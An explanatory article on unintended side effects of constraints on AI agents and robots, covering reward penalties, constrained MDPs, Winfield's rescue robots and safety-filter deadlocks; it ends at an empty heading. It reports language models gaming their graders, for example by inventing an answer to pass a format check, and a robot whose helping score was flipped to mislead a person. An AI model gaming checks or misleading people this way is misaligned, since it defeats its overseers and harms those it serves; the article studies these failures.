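# Side effects of well-intended constraints on artificial agents, and how far they can be foreseen

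## Constraints, side effects and the specification problem

An artificial agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal that people have set for it. Warehouse robots, automated cars and language models that book flights are all agents. Their builders usually add constraints, which are limits on what an agent may do, because a goal alone leaves out most of what could go wrong in pursuing it. An engineer who sends a robot across a room for a box, for example, will also forbid it to hit anyone. Constraints prevent a good deal of harm, but some also cause harm in settings their designers did not foresee.

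*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) describes a mild case from Boston. Automated cars programmed not to run into obstacles stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and would not move. The cars were working as programmed, and any passenger would endorse the rule they followed. But their programming did not include the fact that a car can edge forward, startle the birds and drive on. Their developers later added it.

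The halt was a side effect, meaning an effect of an agent's behaviour that its designers did not intend and did not describe in its instructions. It happened because the rule depended on an unstated assumption, roughly that whatever blocks a road will get out of the way of a waiting car. Most constraints depend on several such assumptions, and nobody has a reason to notice them as long as they hold.

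### Four ways to constrain an agent

At each step, an agent registers the state of its surroundings and takes an action. A learning agent then receives a number, called the reward, from a rule called the reward function. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, which textbooks such as Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) write as π. In reinforcement learning, the agent repeatedly tries actions and shifts its policy towards whatever brings a larger total reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot that earns positive reward as it brings a mug closer to the sink and negative reward if it breaks the mug. Many robots don't learn, and engineers write their policies by hand, but these robots also have goals and limits. An agent's specification is everything its designers wrote down to tell it what to do, including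 both the goal and the constraints.

The simplest constraint on a learning agent is a penalty, a negative number in the reward function, such as minus 100 for every collision. This discourages collisions but does not forbid them, so the agent will still collide whenever the rest of the reward outweighs the penalty.

With a bound, the designers count the harm separately, as a cost, and cap it. The standard mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. (A Markov decision process is the usual model of an agent that acts in steps, where what happens next depends only on the present state and the action.) For tasks of a fixed length, *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a compact version. Let R be the total reward over one run of the task, C the total cost, and d a ceiling that the designers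 choose. The agent needs the policy π that solves

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E stands for the expected value, the average over very many runs under that policy.

A safety filter, or shield, sits between an agent's policy and its motors. It checks each command and changes any that would break a safety condition, but leaves the policy itself unchanged. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a robot that carries a parcel over a narrow bridge where people walk. A shield suits the rule against pushing them into the river because it blocks any step that would do so, regardless of what the robot has learned about delivering quickly.

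The last kind of constraint is the written rule, a sentence or line of code that requires or forbids some kind of act. Dargasz's robot has a duty to rescue anyone who falls into the water and a duty not to push anyone off the bridge. If it can reach a drowning person only by pushing somebody else in, it needs a ranking of the two duties. Anyone can read a rule written in words, but such a rule leaves more to interpretation than a number does.

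### A delivery robot that stays parked

Suppose a robot can make one delivery a day. It earns 10 for the delivery and loses 100 for a collision, and on its usual street the chance of a collision is 12% a trip. (To keep the sum simple, it gets the 10 even if it hits something.) A trip is then worth, on average,

10 − 0.12 × 100 = 10 − 12 = −2

and a day in the garage is worth 0. The best policy is to stay parked, for good, and a learning algorithm that works properly will find it.

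A 12% chance of a collision is absurdly high for a real robot, but a lower chance with a proportionally larger penalty would give the same result. If the reward for a delivery is g, the penalty for a collision is P and the chance of a collision is p, the robot drives when p is below g/P, which is 10% here. On a quieter street with a 1% chance of a collision, the expected value of a trip is 9 and the robot goes out every day. The penalty of 100 therefore relied on an unstated assumption about traffic, although whoever chose it was thinking only about how bad a collision is.

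The parked robot may not be a failure at all. If a collision really does ten times as much harm as a delivery does good, a robot that hits something on roughly one trip in eight should stay parked, and the penalty has worked as intended. There is reason to call it a failure if the designers chose 100 only because it seemed severe enough, or if an undelivered parcel does harm that the reward function leaves out, as it would if the parcel held insulin.

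Now a cap of d = 0.05 collisions a day replaces the penalty. If the robot goes out on a fraction q of days, chosen at random, it earns 10q and has 0.12q collisions a day on average. The cap requires 0.12q ≤ 0.05, so q can be at most 5/12, and the best policy delivers on five days in twelve because earnings rise with q.

| Constraint | Days with a delivery | Average delivery earnings a day | Average collisions a day |
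|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 80 | all | 10 | 0.12 |
| Penalty of 100 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Bound of 0.05 collisions a day | 5 in 12 | 4.17 | 0.05 |
| Bound of 0 collisions a day | none | 0 | 0 |
| Filter that blocks any trip with a risk above 1% | none | 0 | 0 |

A fixed penalty makes the robot drive always or never. The switch comes at 10/0.12, about 83.3: a penalty of 83 sends it out every day, and 84 keeps it in every day. That number has a meaning in the theory. Engineers typically solve the bounded problem by turning it into a penalty problem with an adjustable penalty. In the notation of *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they look for

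min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

where J_r and J_c are the expected totals of reward and cost under the policy π, and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. For the delivery robot the answer is λ = 83.3. At exactly that price the robot neither gains nor loses by driving, and the cap settles how often it goes. A designer who fixes the penalty at 100 has in effect guessed λ, and guessed about 17 too high.

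There is some reason to expect designers to guess high when they set penalties. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, enforcing a bound through a penalty often requires large coefficients that differ from problem to problem, and these can make the agent overly conservative. Designers of reward functions for automated driving also have to choose penalty sizes.

A bound caps only the average number of collisions, so the seven days in the garage don't protect a pedestrian on a day when the robot drives and its chance of a collision is still 12%. One pile-up of five collisions in a hundred days also counts the same as five separate bumps. For rare and severe events, designers can replace the expected cost with a measure of risk, as *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes. Conditional value at risk, for example, is the average over the worst few per cent of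 outcomes. Someone also has to choose the bound d, and setting it to 0 would keep the robot in the garage.

The original penalty of 100 would have worked on a different street map. Suppose there were also a back street where a delivery takes longer and earns only 7, with a 2% chance of a collision. A trip that way would be worth 7 − 2 = 5, so the robot would deliver every day and seldom hit anything. The penalty depended on the robot having a reasonably safe way to do its job, and the first map had none.

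### More effects than anyone can list

The designers of the delivery robot overlooked a couple of numbers. In a real street or house, an action has too many effects for anyone to write them all down. An early form of this difficulty in artificial intelligence is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted to express in logic what an action changes, and found that they also had to express what it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with one formula about painting objects and another about moving them. From these, a program cannot conclude that an object painted blue and then carried into the garden is still blue, because neither formula rules out that moving an object changes its colour. With M actions and N properties, a designer needs almost M × N extra statements about what stays the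 same, so a hundred actions and a thousand properties require nearly 100,000.

Logicians have more or less solved this narrow problem by formalizing the default that things stay as they are unless something changes them. The wider problem of telling which few consequences matter remains unsolved. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard also moves any spoon in the cup, and whether the spoon matters depends on the robot's task.

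The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the point in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to get its spare battery out of a room that contains a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and comes out too. The designers then build R1D1, which must work out the side effects of an act before it acts. R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the room's walls when the bomb explodes. The requirement to check for side effects was well meant, but it kept R1D1 from acting in time. The next model, R2D1, has to separate relevant implications from irrelevant ones, and it is still outside the door adding to its list of things to ignore when its bomb goes off.

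McCarthy thought that Dennett had stretched the term. In his notes on a paper of Dennett's (SAILDART, 1985), he wrote that Dennett seemed to mean the more general problem of expressing what follows from actions and events. Drew McDermott called this the prediction problem, a name McCarthy liked. The name also suits constraints, because whoever writes one has to predict what the agent will do under it in every situation the agent will encounter.

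Two problems related to the frame problem are even more relevant here. The ramification problem is the difficulty of listing an action's indirect effects, and the qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition that must hold for an action to work. Saisubramanian and colleagues name both among the reasons why agents act on incomplete models of the world. Designers face the same difficulty, since an unstated assumption is a condition that somebody failed to list.

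Side effects became a research topic in machine learning largely through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which connected them to the frame problem only tentatively, in a footnote. In the paper's example, a robot has to move a box across a room. If it is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designers can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and "it may not be feasible to identify and penalize every possible disruption". A reward function that mentions only the box implicitly gives no value to everything else in the room, so the agent may wreck any of it for a tiny advantage. Amodei and colleagues expected this to happen more in complex environments. One remedy they discussed was an impact penalty, a general penalty for changing the surroundings.

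On this account, constraints cover what the goal leaves out. But a constraint is also part of the specification, and the people who write it have the same limited view of the room. The specification problem is the difficulty of writing a specification that matches what its designers want in every situation the agent will meet. It applies to constraints such as "do not hit anything" as much as to goals such as "move the box".

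### Gaming a rule and obeying it

The best-known failures of specification are cases of specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the letter of a specification without achieving its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead. In a boat-racing game, another agent earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it circled through the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 such cases.

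Newer systems also game their specifications. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested frontier language models in eight settings and found that every model did so at least sometimes in most of the settings. In one setting, the model had to complete a series of tasks, but the file that should have described one of them was empty. The model had information that the grading program would only check for an answer in roughly the right format, so it could game the task by making one up. The paper also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the rate of gaming was 32% to 170% higher after training. Telling a model not to exploit particular features of its environment lowered the rate a good deal, but not to zero.

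The cars in Boston stood still because they followed the rule about obstacles exactly, without exploiting any loophole. Saisubramanian and colleagues use the case to show that side effects can occur even when an agent's objective agrees with what its users want. The parked delivery robot is harder to classify. On a loose reading it is gaming its specification, because it maximises its reward without delivering parcels, which was the purpose of the whole specification. But it found no loophole. Its designers penalised collisions, and it avoided the penalty by staying parked. It seems better to class it with the cars.

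The distinction matters when repairing the fault. Engineers close a loophole by tightening the specification. Krakovna and colleagues suggest, for example, that the Lego reward should also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Tightening the rule about obstacles in the same way would make the car stop for plastic bags as well as gulls. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that gaming becomes more likely as agents get better at maximising reward. But greater skill makes no difference to a rule that the agent already follows perfectly. To fix such a rule, the designers have to learn something about the world that they did not know, or did not think of, when they wrote it.

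### What counts as foreseeable

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why purposive action has consequences that nobody anticipated. People act in ignorance, because they cannot wait until they know everything. They make errors, often by repeating what worked before in circumstances that have since changed. They may want the immediate result so much that they do not consider other consequences, which Merton called the imperious immediacy of interest. They may feel that their basic values require an act, whatever its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change people's behaviour and so prove false.

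Merton wrote about people and organisations, so his analysis applies to teams of engineers. Immediacy of interest is especially relevant to constraints, because someone writing a rule about collisions is thinking about collisions. Values probably play a part too, since it is hard to ask about a safety rule's drawbacks where everyone agrees that safety comes first. Merton did not always consider ignorance blameworthy. Finding things out takes time and money, and a person who tried to trace every consequence would, like R1D1, still be deliberating when it was time to act.

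"Unanticipated" is a narrower word than "unintended". A doctor who prescribes a drug may foresee nausea without intending it, and accept it for the sake of the cure. Engineers make the same trade when they accept that a cautious car will sometimes stop when it doesn't need to. Merton's own later writing used the two words interchangeably, and much of social science followed, which blurs the difference between effects that were overlooked and effects that were knowingly accepted.

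Anyone who examines a side effect can therefore ask whether someone could have derived it from what people knew at the time, whether anyone predicted it, and whether the designers should have looked for it.

An effect is foreseeable if a specified kind of person, using a specified method, could have predicted it before deployment from what people knew at the time. Unless the person and method are specified, "foreseeable" means very little, because nearly everything looks obvious afterwards. Anyone who has an estimate of the collision rate and can multiply it by 100 could foresee the parked robot. If a capable team missed an effect, that is only weak evidence that nobody could have predicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of novice chess players, who fail to foresee the results of their moves even though they have all the information.

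Actual predictions leave records, such as a memo, a published paper or a complaint from a fire department. A dated prediction with sound reasoning is the best evidence that someone could have worked out the effect in advance. It also raises the possibility that the designers knew about the effect and went ahead anyway. The absence of a record proves much less, since companies seldom publish their engineers' worries.

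Whether the designers should have looked for this side effect depends on how much effort that would have taken and how much harm was at stake. Saisubramanian and colleagues hold that designers cannot in practice anticipate every side effect. That is true, but it is easily misused as an excuse, because a team that cannot list every effect may still be able to find the one that matters. They also observe that side effects which keep an agent from finishing its task are relatively easy to identify, and a constraint that stops a car has that kind of effect. A day spent asking Boston drivers what stands in the road might well have revealed the problem with gulls. Still, the harm was small and the repair simple, so it was probably reasonable to let the cars encounter the gulls and learn from that. This choice would have been much harder to defend if an ambulance had been stuck behind one of the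 cars.

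## A robot built to keep every person from harm

The rule that stopped the cars in Boston covered only harm a car might cause by hitting something. A more demanding constraint also requires a robot to step in when something else is about to harm a person. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and two colleagues gave a small robot such a constraint. It worked every time when nobody else was present and when one person was in danger, but it did not always work when two people were in danger.

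*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) starts from a thought experiment in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot can turn left, go straight, turn right or stand still. Before it moves, it simulates each action and predicts the result for itself and for the person. It scores each result for danger, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, with 4 for a slow collision.

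| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person short of the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that leaves the person least unsafe. In the table, only a right turn makes a difference to the person, so the robot turns right and bumps into her, whereas a robot simply banned from collisions would have let her fall.

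Winfield and colleagues remark that this rule closely matches the first of Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They named their robot A, after Asimov, but they don't suggest that following part of his laws makes a robot ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept.

They call the robot's simulator a consequence engine. On Robohub, a robotics news site, Winfield described it as a governor, which rules out some actions and leaves the choice among the others to the ordinary controller. It is therefore a constraint, but when only one action helps the person, ruling out all the others amounts to requiring a rescue.

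### The three trials

The real robot, A, was an e-puck, a small wheeled machine, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. A second e-puck, H, stood in for the person. H could steer around obstacles, but it had no information about the hole and drove straight at it. A had to save H by getting in its way, so that H's obstacle avoidance would turn it aside.

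Every half second, A's consequence engine took the positions and headings of both robots from a tracking system. It then simulated ten seconds of each of about 30 possible moves, each to a different point on a grid around the hole and A's goal. It simulated H as continuing in a straight line at the same speed. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real time, so half a second was enough for the 300 simulated seconds that 30 moves required.

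The engine had 30 moves to compare, so it scored them with a formula instead of a hand-made table. One term raised the score of moves that took A towards its goal. A second, stronger term did the same for moves towards H, but only when the simulation showed H in danger. The engine also lowered the score of moves that would take A into the hole. A carried out the move with the highest total, and half a second later the engine started again from scratch.

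In the first trial, A was alone, and its goal was placed so that the direct route led through the hole. A went around the hole in every run. In the second trial, with H present, A left its route, intercepted H and then went on to its goal, again in every run. H never drove in a perfectly straight line, and the simulated robots didn't behave exactly like the real ones, but A constantly restarted its predictions. Each new prediction corrected the last, and the errors shrank as A came closer.

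The third trial added another stand-in, H2. Both stand-ins started equally far from the hole and pointed towards it, so that A would detect the two dangers at about the same time. In the 33 runs, A saved one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, according to a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014). It therefore saved at least one in about 58% of runs, and 22 of the 66 stand-ins overall.

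In each of the 14 failures, A had time to save one stand-in. In the videos, A started towards one, turned towards the other almost at once, and lost the time it needed to save either. In one run, A's engine detected both dangers at 5.7 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds A had missed its chance. It then turned round and drove to its own goal. Robots under a strict safety condition sometimes halt, but A never did.

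The two rescues had nearly equal scores, so a small error in a measured position could change which one ranked higher. The engine chose again every half second, or about ten times between 5.7 and 10.5 seconds. It kept no memory of earlier choices, so it did not favour a rescue already under way. Changing direction wasted time. A could move at most 10 cm a second and the stand-ins about 7, so if A spent one second going towards H and another coming back, it ended where it had started while both stand-ins moved about 14 cm nearer the hole.

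Without the rule, A would not have tried to save anyone, so even in the third trial the constraint did more good than harm. The 14 failures are a loss only compared with a robot that picks one person and keeps going toward them.

### Adding a second person on paper

The rule refers to "the human", with the unstated assumption that no more than one person would be in danger at a time. Adding a column for a second person to the table reveals the problem. Heading for H scores 4 for H and 10 for H2, while heading for H2 scores 10 for H and 4 for H2. Both total 14, so the rule gives no way to choose between them. Anyone who also knew that the engine chose again every half second, with no memory, could have worked out that A might swing back and forth. The proportion of failures was harder to predict because it depended on tiny differences in where and when the robots started.

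The designers foresaw the tie. They added H2 to create a dilemma and decided against a rule for settling it. They write that A saved someone surprisingly often, which they attribute to noise that happened to break the symmetry. They seem to have discovered the dithering from the videos. A laboratory with toy robots is a good place to discover such behavior, and nobody could reasonably blame them for it.

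Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) analysed the engine more formally in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* but did not find the dithering. They rebuilt the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two people, each with a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole at every turn. Using a model checker, a program that examines every possible course of events, they proved that the robot always reached its goal. They also found that the first person never fell in, but the second did with a probability of about 72%, because the robot's first move always took it to a far corner, leaving the hole between it and the second person. No balanced dilemma arose, and even if one had, the robot could not have abandoned a rescue halfway, because it could reach any square in a single turn.

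Dennis and colleagues also proved that the engine selects an action that leaves a person in the hole only when every other action would do so too. This guarantee applies to single choices, so it does not rule out dithering, which arises over a series of choices that can each be correct. They also acknowledge that because the engine simulates one action at a time, it cannot detect when a harmless-looking action leads to a position from which only bad actions remain.

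The same limit caused a different failure in a later robot. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) describe a more general consequence engine, which they call an ethical layer. They built it into a Nao, a humanoid robot, and programmed it to follow all three of Asimov's laws. The second law requires the robot to obey people and the third requires it to protect itself, but each gives way to the laws before it. They chose the laws as a convenient starting point and expected them to suit few practical uses, if any. The robot passed four tests with one stand-in for a person. Then two stand-ins walked towards two dangerous places at different speeds, and the robot went to save the slower one, who was further from danger. Vanderelst and Winfield write that this behaviour "was not foreseen by us".

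They could have calculated it. The layer scored each person's safety as

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the predicted final distance from the danger in metres, and it added the two people's scores. Suppose the robot can stop the slow walker 1 m from danger or the fast one 0.4 m from danger. Whoever it leaves alone reaches the danger and scores 0.08. The first choice totals 1.00 + 0.08 = 1.08 and the second 0.82 + 0.08 = 0.90, so the slow walker wins. A sensible rescuer would stop the fast walker first and then try for the other, but the layer never compared sequences of actions.

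Vanderelst and Winfield propose formal verification as the remedy. A model checker can only test the properties people specify, so it would help with this fault only if someone thought to check that the person nearest to danger comes first. Anyone who thought of that check would already have foreseen most of the problem.

### The cost of sticking to a choice

An obvious fix for dithering is to make the robot remember its first choice and keep to it. In slides for a 2015 workshop, *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu call this "just as bad". That seems too harsh given the third trial, where there was time for one rescue in each of the 14 failures, and a robot that kept to its choice would probably have made it. But the first choice rests on the earliest prediction, which is also the least accurate. If H turned aside of its own accord, a committed robot would keep chasing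 it while H2 fell into the hole. The designers would have to add a rule for what counts as a good enough reason to switch, and that rule would rest on assumptions too.

One compromise is to let the robot switch only when the new option is clearly better. The journal version of the ethical layer, described in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), imposes the best action only if it scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best. This margin stops the robot from changing course because of noise. The paper tests the rule with only one stand-in for a person. If two people were in equal danger, the rule as worded would impose neither rescue. A robot already on its way to one of them would carry on, as it should, but a robot that had not yet started a rescue might continue towards its own goal.

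Winfield and colleagues had a different reason for not breaking the tie. They held that a rule for choosing between two people should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. This is persuasive for a rule that ranks people, for instance by age. It is less persuasive for a coin toss whose result the robot remembers, because the toss gives both people the same chance and saves one of them. Choosing by lot is an ethical decision, but so was leaving the robot without a rule, and as a result both stand-ins ended up in the hole 14 times.

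### Reversing the sign

To protect someone, a robot has to predict what she will do and what would be good for her. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how easily the same predictions can be used for other purposes. Their experiment imitates a shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two Nao robots shared an arena with two places marked as buttons, one correct and one incorrect. One robot stood in for the player, and only the other, her assistant, had the answer.

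About once a second, the assistant inferred from the player's direction which button she was heading for. It then simulated five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either. It assumed she would go wherever it pointed. It scored each outcome for the player (q_h) and for itself (q_e), using the same formula as before, but with d as the distance from the incorrect button. A single line of code determined which score the assistant maximised, and the authors ran three versions of that line.

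| Score maximised | Player heads for the correct button | Player heads for the incorrect button |
|---|---|---|
| q_h (ethical) | Assistant does nothing | Assistant points to the correct button and she switches |
| q_e (competitive) | Assistant goes to the correct button and blocks her | Assistant takes the correct button and leaves her to her mistake |
| −q_h (aggressive) | Assistant points to the incorrect button and she switches | Assistant does nothing |

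Unlike dithering, this requires somebody to change the specification, so it isn't a side effect in the same sense. But it does expose another unstated assumption, that whoever controls that line of code wishes the player well. Vanderelst and Winfield worry about dishonest manufacturers, owners or technicians who choose bad settings, and most of all hackers who might turn a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons. They think that encrypting the rules or checking them against a secure server would not stop a determined attacker.

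In the 2016 preprint of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots, together with laws to prevent their misuse. By the 2018 version, they had "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into real robots whose failure could endanger people, even under strong regulation. Winfield wrote in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018) that he had changed his mind.

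The authors call the experimental result "hardly surprising". Any program that maximises a score will do the opposite if someone puts a minus sign in front of the score, whether or not the score concerns ethics. The player was a robot programmed to obey every hint, whereas a person who lost twice on her assistant's advice would probably stop taking it. The authors also had free access to the code, so the experiment shows how little an attacker would have to change, but not how hard it would be to gain access to the code.

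The case against ethical layers therefore depends on comparing robots that have one with robots that don't, which the experiment didn't do. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that the layer is uniquely vulnerable because it concentrates a robot's behaviour in a few rules. But in 2016 they had recommended a separate layer, partly because engineers can inspect and verify it on its own. A small set of rules is also easier to guard. Others in the field think that the need outweighs the danger. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Ben Byford argues that research on machines that make moral choices should continue because automated cars must often act faster than a person could decide. Winfield, a co-author of that paper, defends the research as science but remains sceptical about real-world use.

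A robot without the ethical layer would still be able to predict what people will do. An automated car has to predict where pedestrians will walk just to avoid hitting them, and someone who took control of the car could use those predictions to hit them deliberately.

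## Safety filters that stop a robot short of its goal

Unlike Robot A, which failed while driving back and forth, some robots fail by standing still. For one common kind of safety filter, an engineer can calculate in advance where the robot will stop. These filters rely on a control barrier function, a formula that gives every position of the robot a safety score. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) lists adaptive cruise control, walking robots and aircraft among their uses.

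The score, h(x), is at least 0 wherever the robot is safe and negative everywhere else. For a robot that must stay off a wall, h can simply be its distance from the wall. An ordinary controller proposes a command u_nom that would take the robot towards its goal, and the filter replaces it with the command u that solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom(x)‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h would change under the command u, and α is an increasing function that equals 0 at 0. In many designs, including those in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), α multiplies h by a positive constant. If the constant is 1 per second, a robot 2 m from the wall may approach it at up to 2 m/s, and a robot 10 cm away at up to 10 cm/s.

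The filter guarantees that a robot which starts in the safe set, the region where h is at least 0, never leaves it. At the edge of the set h is 0, so the condition forbids any command that would lower it further. The guarantee holds only if the engineers' model of the robot's motion is right and some permitted command exists at every point. It doesn't ensure that the robot reaches its goal. At each instant the filter chooses the permitted command closest to the proposed one, on the unstated assumption that a robot steered this way will eventually get there.

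### A wall and a disc

Suppose a robot moves on a plane and can set its velocity directly. Its goal is the origin, and its controller always proposes the velocity −x, where x is the robot's position. This velocity points straight at the goal, so without obstacles the robot reaches it from any starting point.

Now put a wall between the lines x1 = 1 and x1 = 3, reaching 10 m to either side of the goal and with slightly rounded corners. The robot starts on the far side, at (5, 1). In front of the wall h is x1 − 3, so with a constant of 1 the filter requires u1 ≥ −(x1 − 3). The controller proposes u1 = −x1, which is always too fast by 3. The filter slows the robot to the permitted speed and leaves its sideways motion alone:

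u1 = −(x1 − 3), u2 = −x2

x1(t) = 3 + 2e^(−t), x2(t) = e^(−t)

After three seconds the robot is at (3.10, 0.05). It then approaches (3, 0) and stays there, although it could reach the goal by a route of about 21 m round the end of the wall. A larger constant would make it brake later, but it would stop at the same place. If somebody pushed it two metres along the wall, it would slide back.

Replace the wall with a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 0). Its far edge is also at (3, 0), and a robot that arrives there along the line x2 = 0 halts too, because its proposed velocity of (−3, 0) points straight into the disc and the filter cancels all of it. But a robot that starts at (5, 1) goes round. Let θ be the robot's angle around the disc, measured from (3, 0). When the robot is at the edge, the filter removes the part of its velocity that points into the disc. The rest carries it along the edge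 at the rate

dθ/dt = 2 sin θ

This is 0 at θ = 0, but from any other angle the robot moves further round. After a one-degree nudge, it takes about 2.6 seconds to reach 120°, where the way to the goal is clear. Only a robot that starts exactly on the line stays there, and the slightest noise in a real robot's sensors or wheels would free it.

The difference comes from how the distance to the goal changes along each obstacle. On the face of the wall, (3, 0) is the nearest point to the goal, so any step sideways takes the robot further away and the controller pulls it back. On the disc, (3, 0) is the furthest point, so a step in either direction brings the robot closer. To get round the wall, the robot would first have to go from 3 m to more than 10 m from its goal. The controller never commands this detour, and the filter makes only the smallest correction that safety requires.

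Engineers use the word equilibrium for a place where the robot would stay forever. The equilibrium at the wall is stable, because the robot returns to it after a push. The one on the disc is a saddle, which attracts the robot along one line and repels it to either side of that line. When a safety constraint and a goal cancel out and leave the robot standing still, this is usually called deadlock.

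### Where the resting points are

*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) showed that a robot can get stuck behind a disc as well as behind a wide wall. The paper studied a popular variant of the filter that has no separate controller. Instead, a second condition requires that V, a number that measures how far the robot is from its goal, keep falling. Breaking this condition incurs a penalty, but the program may never break the safety condition.

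In their example V is ½(6x1² + x2²), which pulls the robot towards the vertical axis more strongly than down along it. The disc has radius 1.5 and centre (0, 3). One robot started at (4, 4), well clear of the disc, but got stuck on top of it at (0, 4.5).

Their theorem gives a condition under which such a point is stable. For a robot that sets its velocity directly in the plane, the condition amounts to comparing the obstacle's curvature at the resting point with that of the curve along which V stays constant. (Curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits best.) If the obstacle is flatter, it sticks out on both sides of the curve, so the point is stable because the robot would have to raise V to get past.

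| Obstacle | Curvature of the obstacle | Curvature of the curve of constant V | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, equal pull in all directions | 0 | 0.33 | stuck |
| Disc of radius 1, equal pull | 1 | 0.33 | gets round |
| Disc of radius 1.5, pull of 6 to 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | stuck |

Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, located every resting point for a much wider class of systems. Some lie in open space, far from any obstacle, because violating the arrival condition carries a smaller penalty than using a stronger command. Raising p, which sets the penalty for violation, can help. For one robot whose own dynamics push it away from the goal, these points lie within √(2/p) of the goal, so a high p lets it get close. But a robot whose own dynamics pull it towards the goal can still get stuck at an obstacle. With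 a disc of radius 2 centred at (0, 4), this can happen at (0, 6), whatever the value of p.

The plain filter, with a separate controller, is better behaved. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that it creates unwanted resting points only at the edge of the safe set. For the robot in the plane, these lie where the proposed velocity points straight into the obstacle. Changing α or h does not move them as long as the safe set stays the same, so an engineer cannot remove them by making the filter more or less cautious.

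Mestres and colleagues also found that, around a single bounded obstacle in the plane, there is always one more saddle than stable points, so the total number of resting points is odd. This excludes degenerate cases, such as their example with a whole line of resting points. The disc has one saddle. The wall has three resting points, a stable one at (3, 0) and a saddle on each of its two far corners.

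Every such obstacle creates at least one stopping point, because the number of these points is always odd. The reason is topological. Robots that start far to one side of the obstacle go around it on that side. A controller whose commands vary smoothly with position can't switch sides abruptly, so between the two groups there is a dividing line on which the robot goes around neither side. A single saddle point is therefore the best a smooth controller can achieve, and in practice it does little harm.

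### Safe but still moving

A filtered robot can also fail without coming to rest. Mestres and colleagues describe a three-dimensional system with a ball between it and its goal. If the system starts on a particular circle on the ball's surface, it goes round that circle forever. In two dimensions, a large enough α rules out such cycles, so every bounded path ends at a resting point.

*Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) examines nearly the simplest case: two state variables, a linear controller that works well by itself, and one straight boundary. Even here, the filtered system's state can oscillate or grow without bound while staying on the safe side of the boundary. One of the paper's examples is a vehicle with a limit on its sideslip.

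Whether a system returns to its goal can depend on α, and a lower α makes the filter intervene earlier. In a lightly damped example with α below 0.2955, the system returned only from starting points inside a closed loop, so the more cautious setting confined recovery to a bounded region. The loop opened when α rose above that value, although some starting points still led away from the goal.

Some runaways are caused by the constraint itself rather than by the filter that enforces it. Mestres and colleagues proved that for any linear system with fewer controls than state variables, there is a safe set within which every possible controller lets some paths run off to infinity. A better way of enforcing such a constraint would not help.

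### What the repairs require

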